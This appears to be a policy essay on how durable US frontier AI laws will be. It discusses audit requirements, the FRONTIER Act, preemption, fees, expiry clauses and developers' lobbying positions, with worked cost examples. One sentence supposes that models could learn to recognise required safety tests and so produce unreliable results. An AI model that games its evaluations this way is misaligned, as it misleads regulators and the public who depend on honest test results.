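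In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan measured how long major federal laws of the post-war decades lasted before Congress amended them. They found that the political conditions when a law passed affected how long it lasted unchanged. Laws passed under divided government, when one party held the presidency and the other controlled at least one house of Congress, tended to be amended sooner. Any federal AI law that passes in 2027 will pass under divided government, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

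*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked terminations and spending changes among the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. It found that a programme was more likely to be ended or cut when the party balance in Congress had moved away from what it was when the programme was created. This contradicts the common belief that government programmes never end.

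Even a modest rise in a programme's yearly risk of ending can noticeably reduce its chance of lasting a decade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has a 3% chance of ending in any year. It then has a 74% chance of surviving ten years. If political change raises the yearly risk to 4.5%, its chance of surviving ten years falls to 63%.

The two studies are better evidence that later elections matter than they are of how long an AI law will last. Maltzman and Shipan measured amendments, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so their results don't show how often laws are rolled back. Berry, Burden and Howell studied programmes that mostly give out money, and grant recipients have a reason to defend those programmes that companies paying for audits don't have. The theory also leaves much of what happened to the state AI laws unexplained. For example, New York's governor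 weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect, although control of the state's government had not changed.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

There are only about a dozen large frontier developers, too few to measure the effect of an AI audit the way the SEC compared types of public company. If 4% of them had a serious failure each year, there would be about one failure every two years, and at 2.5% there would be about one every three years. It would take decades to tell these rates apart, so a legislature deciding whether to keep the Illinois audit will have to rely mostly on individual cases.

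The small number of companies covered also changes the politics. Sarbanes-Oxley came to cover fewer companies because thousands of small ones could plausibly say it cost them too much. The state AI laws already spare smaller developers the heavier duties, so companies have less to gain from that argument. Opposition is more likely to come from a few very large companies, each of which can afford its own lobbyists. But if one of them prefers a common rule, that rule has the support of a large share of the industry.

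The defenders of greenhouse gas reporting include businesses with an interest in the data. AI incident reports are mostly confidential, and the public summaries will contain little that a company could use for planning. If a state stopped collecting the reports, few people outside the government would lose information they use.

Frontier AI also changes much faster than accounting or banking. Auditors of internal controls have worked to the same basic standard since 2007, but a standard for testing AI models might need rewriting several times in one governor's term, and each revision would give opponents another chance to weaken it. A computing threshold can start to miss dangerous models within a year or two, even if politicians leave it unchanged, whereas inflation of 3% a year takes more than 20 years to halve the real value of a $50 billion threshold for banks.

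Banks and public companies fail in ways people can see. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve had detailed reports from the bank and could calculate, month by month, how far the bank would have fallen short of the old rules. AI laws are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened, so a government that loosens them may see no bad result for years, whether or not the risk has risen. If the government has also stopped collecting test results and incident reports, investigators may not be able to work out later what the old rules would have caught.

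Finally, these older rules are all federal, while the frontier AI duties now in American law were imposed by states. A new president can't postpone an Illinois deadline the way EPA postponed its own, but Congress can override all three state laws with one statute. It could not do that to a rule that dozens of countries had each adopted.

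## Proposals for making the rules last

A company that expects a rule to disappear has less reason to invest in complying with it efficiently. Suppose Congress passes a law like the FRONTIER Act, and Northlake can buy a $12 million system that gathers evidence for its assessors automatically. The system would save $4 million a year for five years in staff time and fees, but only while the law stands.

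If Northlake were sure the law would last, it would save $20 million and come out $8 million ahead. Suppose instead that each year there is a 15% chance that the government repeals the law before that year's saving arrives. The expected savings are then

*$4 million × (0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + 0.85⁴ + 0.85⁵) = $12.6 million*

This barely covers the price. At a 25% chance of repeal, the expected savings are only $9.2 million, so Northlake waits. Northlake breaks even when the yearly chance of repeal is about one in six, or one in eight if it discounts later savings at 5% a year.

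While it waits, Northlake spends $4 million a year more on compliance than it needs to, and its lobbyists can cite that cost as a reason for repeal. Fear of stricter rules can also make Northlake wait. If there is a 10% chance each year of repeal and another 10% chance of a stricter rule that makes the system useless, the combined risk is 19%, which is enough to make it wait.

Auditors face the same choice when they decide whether to hire. Suppose a firm could spend $600,000 recruiting and training a team that would earn it $200,000 a year in profit for five years. The ratio of cost to yearly gain is the same as Northlake's, so the firm also breaks even at a one-in-six yearly chance of repeal. But people are easier to move to other work than specialised software, so auditors with other customers can tolerate much more political risk. If the firm could recover half its $600,000 by reassigning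 the team after a repeal, it would hire at any yearly risk up to about 34%.

### What each design protects against

A later government can attack a rule in several ways, and most designs protect against only some of them. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Design | New president's order | Hostile regulator | Budget cut | New legislative majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in statute | Good | Little | None | None |
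| Minimum that officials may only tighten | Good | Some | None | None |
| Published reasons and expert advice | Some | Some | None | None |
| Fee funding | None | None | Good | None |
| Independent agency | Some | Some | None | None |
| Duties in several jurisdictions | Good | Good | Good | Some |
| Audit terms in private contracts and insurance | Good | Good | Good | Some |
| Liability protection tied to audits | Good | Good | Good | Little |

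### Duties in statute

A federal statute, unlike an executive order, stays in force until Congress repeals it. On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would legally require government review of powerful models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

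The bill also lets a developer release the model if the government misses its deadline. This protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but it lets a later government disable the review by cutting staff. If developers submitted 30 models in a year and the NSA had enough staff to review only 12, the other 18 could be released unreviewed without any change to the statute.

A statute also needs someone willing to enforce it. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the FRONTIER Act's reports could sue developers for breaking the act. Licensed assessors could also refer violations to them. This is a useful safeguard if the federal government ignores the law, especially since Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

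But the safeguard can fail, because a state's case stops if the US attorney general sues over the same violation. It resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution. A hostile attorney general could probably end a strong state case by suing and settling for a token sum. Congress could prevent this by letting states continue their cases when the federal settlement is far below the penalty the law allows.

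The FRONTIER Act also tries to protect developers from sudden tightening of the rules. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Act's emergency orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as export control, as the government did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

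### Minimums, reasons and expert advice

Legislators can set a minimum that officials may raise but not lower. The FRONTIER Act partly does this for safety frameworks. It lists nine subjects that every framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the use of third parties, and the Under Secretary's regulations must address all of them. But the Act doesn't say how strict the regulations must be on each subject. One Under Secretary could require Northlake to keep its model weights on isolated machines, and the next could require only a paragraph about passwords.

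A stronger minimum would require specific steps, such as having an assessor test every model with its filters switched off. Officials couldn't waive that test out of leniency, but they also couldn't drop it if they learned that it no longer revealed anything. The experts who advised California's governor after he vetoed SB 1047 recommended adaptive thresholds in their final report, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). Thresholds adapt badly if officials may only tighten them or, as with the FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds, only loosen them.

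Requiring officials to publish reasons and take expert advice makes changes slower and more visible without forbidding them. It also lets opponents challenge those reasons in court. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down the Reagan administration's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency hadn't explained it adequately.

The FRONTIER Act already requires public comment on every regulation. It also provides for expert panels, but only to advise on granting and revoking assessors' licences. Congress could have the panels advise on thresholds and framework requirements too, and publish their advice, including any dissents. Consultation would delay tightening the rules as much as loosening them. If a new model turned out to be dangerous in a way the rules didn't cover, officials would still have to consult and wait before changing them.

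### Money and independence

Fees from developers can keep a regulator running when legislators cut its budget. New York and Illinois already charge them. The FRONTIER Act would too, but its fees would cover only the cost of registering large developers. The Under Secretary would still need money from Congress for most of the work, which is licensing assessors and reading incident reports.

Funding all of it with fees could be expensive for developers. If twelve developers split equally the $100 million that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the federal testing centre needs, each would pay $8.3 million a year, about twice the maximum that all the existing duties would cost Northlake. The regulator would also depend on a few companies for its income, and they would expect a say in how it spent the money.

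An independent agency protects the people in charge of the rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the large developers' proposals. Anthropic wants a new agency that could test models and block dangerous releases. Google wants a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. OpenAI would build up the existing federal testing centre instead, and doesn't address whether the centre should be able to block a release.

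Creating an agency by law, whether new or old, does not guarantee its independence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary and could presumably dismiss them. A fixed term would help, but only if the courts enforced it. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, even though Congress had tried to protect them from such dismissals. A president would have less influence over FARO, but the companies that paid for it would have more.

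According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards and that independent auditors check that developers meet them before release. The institute could update its standards as the science improved, but it is part of the Commerce Department, so a future secretary could press it to weaken them.

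### Review dates and expiry dates

A scheduled review makes officials reconsider a rule at set times, but the rule continues if they do nothing. An expiry clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. The difference matters most when legislators can't agree, as is usual in Congress.

If a law expires every four years and each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the law has a 64% chance of surviving two renewals, even if nobody campaigns against it. Some renewals would fail by accident, for example because of a crowded legislative calendar or a dispute about an unrelated bill.

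An expiry date also affects when companies invest. With one year left and a 70% chance of renewal, Northlake could expect to gain $3.2 million over five years by buying its $12 million system immediately. If it waited for the vote and bought only after a renewal, it could expect to gain $5.6 million. Investment would therefore fall before each expiry date and recover afterwards, and an audit firm would have the same reason to postpone hiring.

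The argument for letting safety rules expire is that nobody yet knows which ones work, and legislatures rarely repeal those that don't. A scheduled review would provide much of the same benefit if reviewers had to publish evidence about costs and failures, but legislators could ignore the review. One compromise would be to let individual technical requirements expire while keeping the basic duties to test, report and submit to audits.

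### Several jurisdictions at once

A duty imposed in several places is harder to repeal than a duty imposed in one. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each have a 15% chance a year of repealing the same duty and decide independently. Each law would then have a 44% chance of surviving five years, and the chance that at least one survives would be 83%. In practice, the chance that at least one survives would be lower, because the same companies lobby in all three states.

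Congress could also end all three state duties at once by preempting them. If there were a 10% chance of that each year, the chance that at least one duty survived five years would fall from 83% to 49%. Preemption therefore matters more to whether the duties last than any one state legislature's support for them.

Proposals differ on when Congress should override state AI laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace state duties on catastrophic risk with what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) calls a uniform national standard. Trahan's planned rewrite would override only weaker state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework.

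Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would leave states their full authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong federal framework. Implementation matters because the FRONTIER Act's assessment duty starts only after Commerce licenses an assessor. If state powers ended when the bill passed, a slow or hostile department could leave developers with neither a state nor a federal assessment.

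Illinois is the only state that requires an audit, so parallel laws protect the audit less than they protect the safety frameworks and incident reports. Europe offers a partial backup that Congress can't repeal. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites AVERI, a research institute that campaigns for audits of frontier developers, for the point that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But those evaluators test models and don't check whether developers comply.

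Parallel duties also make bad rules harder to remove. If experts found that one of the required reports was useless, Northlake would still have to write it until several legislatures dropped the requirement.

### Demand for audits outside the law

Some proposals give developers a reason to buy an audit even after a legislature stops requiring one. For example, governments can make an audit a condition of selling to them. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes such a condition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

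A new president could change federal purchasing rules quickly, though contracts already signed might keep their audit terms until they ended. State purchasing rules are better protected, because even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set their own. A state's leverage depends on how much it buys. A state that bought $20 million of services a year from Northlake, half of it profit, could easily get the company to pay $1.35 million for a thorough audit. If the state bought only $2 million, the audit would cost more than the $1 million profit, and Northlake would do better to give up the customer.

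Private customers can write similar terms into their contracts. A bank could require a yearly audit report from Northlake and reserve the right to cancel if it didn't receive one. Insurers have a stronger reason to ask for audits, since they pay when something goes wrong. If Northlake paid $10 million a year for liability cover and the insurer gave audited companies a 15% discount, the $1.5 million saved would pay for a thorough audit.

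Insurance is less helpful for the disasters that frontier laws address. An insurer whose payout is capped at $500 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, and it may exclude such events. Customers and insurers may also accept a limited audit that covers only the risks they care about. Their contract terms help audits last, but mostly audits of ordinary failures.

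Legislators can also offer audited companies some protection in court. California's SB 813 does this weakly, by letting a court consider a developer's audit without being bound by it. If Northlake expects to lose an average of $5 million a year to lawsuits, and an audit would cut that by 30%, the $1.5 million saved would again cover the cost of the audit. Northlake would still have this incentive if legislators repealed the audit requirement, as long as people could still sue. It would lose the incentive if legislators protected all developers from lawsuits, because it would no longer need an audit to get protection.

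Stronger protection from liability would attract more companies but do more damage if the audits were poor. A developer could buy a superficial audit and avoid compensating people harmed by its model. Legislators could limit this risk by tying the protection to a minimum depth of audit and withdrawing it if the company hid evidence from its auditor.

### Whether a government should bind later ones

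The democratic objection to these proposals is that voters should be able to change their minds. If they elect a government that promised to loosen AI rules, it seems wrong for an earlier government to have prevented it from doing so.

The usual reply is that under nearly all these designs, the legislature can still repeal the law by an ordinary vote. The designs restrict officials, who have to publish their reasons or keep to the minimum that elected legislators set. This reply answers the objection fairly well for fee funding and the requirement to publish reasons.

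That answer is weaker for a federal minimum that only Congress can lower. Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, 41 senators could keep a law in force long after a majority of the chamber had turned against it. They could also block attempts to strengthen a weak law. A government that overrides state laws with a weak federal standard therefore binds its successors just as much as one that passes a strict audit rule.

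A law is easier to defend on democratic grounds when it has sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring note that Democrats and Republicans both support bills requiring frontier developers to have risk frameworks. Suhas Subramanyan, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, called it imperfect but wanted a bill that could pass and be signed. Such a compromise may start weaker but last longer than a strict law that one party passes alone, because neither party will have promised to repeal it. CSIS finds that moderate state bills have become law while the most burdensome have failed, but this doesn't show that moderate laws last longer.

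### Whether durable rules would freeze bad ones

The technical objection to durable rules is that they can preserve mistakes. Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including third-party audits and severe-risk tests, depend on methods that don't yet exist. Anthropic also admits in its Advanced AI Framework (2026) that it is more confident about some of its proposals than others.

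If a statute required a $1.9 million laboratory trial every year, and scientists developed an equally good $200,000 test in 2030, Northlake would waste $1.7 million a year until legislators amended the statute. Requiring a test that models had learned to recognise would be worse, because the company would pay for it and the public would trust an unreliable result.

The standard proposal is to put the duty in the statute and leave the method to experts. The statute would require Northlake to measure biological risk each year and let an outsider check the result, and a regulator would update the list of acceptable tests. This would avoid wasting the $1.7 million. But a hostile regulator could then approve a cheap and useless test, so the design loses much of the protection it was meant to provide.

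A legislature could reduce that danger by letting a developer replace a required test only after the regulator publishes evidence that the new one detects at least as much. It could also write into law what a good assessment needs under any method, such as access, since assessors will need to see the unfiltered model in 2035 as much as in 2028. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that current rules require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them, and that policymakers should insist on deep, secure access.

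### Developers who ask for audits

In September 2026, OpenAI backed a federal audit requirement for the first time. The company supported only parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, although some reports say it supported the whole bill. Pielemeier and colleagues describe the range of positions other large developers have taken.

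| Company | Outside checks | Government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Required, with assessors assigned at random | New agency that can block a release |
| OpenAI | Every state law should require independent audits | Stronger federal testing centre |
| Google | Yearly, by established audit firms, at first only on whether a company followed its own process | Supervises an industry-funded body to which developers certify their own models |
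| Microsoft (in 2023) | Outside testing as part of licensing | New body that licenses models and data centres |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Sees partly trained models, but doesn't review releases |

Support from the companies that have to pay for audits should make audit laws more stable. A legislator who wants to repeal the Illinois audit requirement can't easily claim that it is ruining an industry whose leaders asked for it. Companies that have already paid for compliance also have a reason to keep their rivals under the same requirement.

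But the Illinois audit would cost Northlake at most 0.03% of its revenue, so a company can sincerely support it and still oppose a requirement that might delay a release. Companies can also change their positions quickly. OpenAI once told the US Commerce Department that voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before release, and Anthropic has dropped its own pledge to pause development.

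The opposite worry is capture, in which developers shape the rules to suit themselves. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) warned of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The paper also noted that the industry's proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and maps both industry interference and government complicity in it.

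Google's proposal fits this worry best, because it would have auditors start from the company's own process, give audited companies procedural protections, and put an industry-funded body in charge. Anthropic's fits it less well, because random assignment would stop the company from choosing a friendly assessor. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's framework would also tie penalties to global revenue and raise them for repeated violations. These terms would hurt Anthropic if it broke the rules, but they would hurt its competitors too, so they don't prove that the company is acting against its own interests.

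Experts move between developers and regulators as well. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are unsurprising in a field with so few specialists, and they don't show that any of the three gave biased advice. But many of the people who could advise a regulator have worked for a developer or may soon do so.

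Auditors could become a separate group with an interest in defending the law. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, and firms that earn audit fees will have a reason to oppose repeal. They would be a small lobby, though, since twelve thorough audits would bring in about $10 million a year, including payments for outside specialists. Auditors might also defend requirements that produce fees without making anyone safer.

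Developers' support probably makes a modest audit requirement more likely to last but harder to tighten. Miranda Bogen, a co-author of the CDT paper, points out that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. Developers disagree most about those tools, such as compulsory fixes or a power to stop a release. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump prefers "self-policing".

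Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act will be a better test of the companies' support for audits. OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement when the bill would also have replaced state rules with a single standard. The company wants such a standard, and in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* it asks Congress to turn the emerging state consensus into a national framework. If Trahan lets stricter state laws stand, developers would face the audit requirement without getting a single standard. Any company that then withdrew its support would probably have valued the single standard more than the audit.
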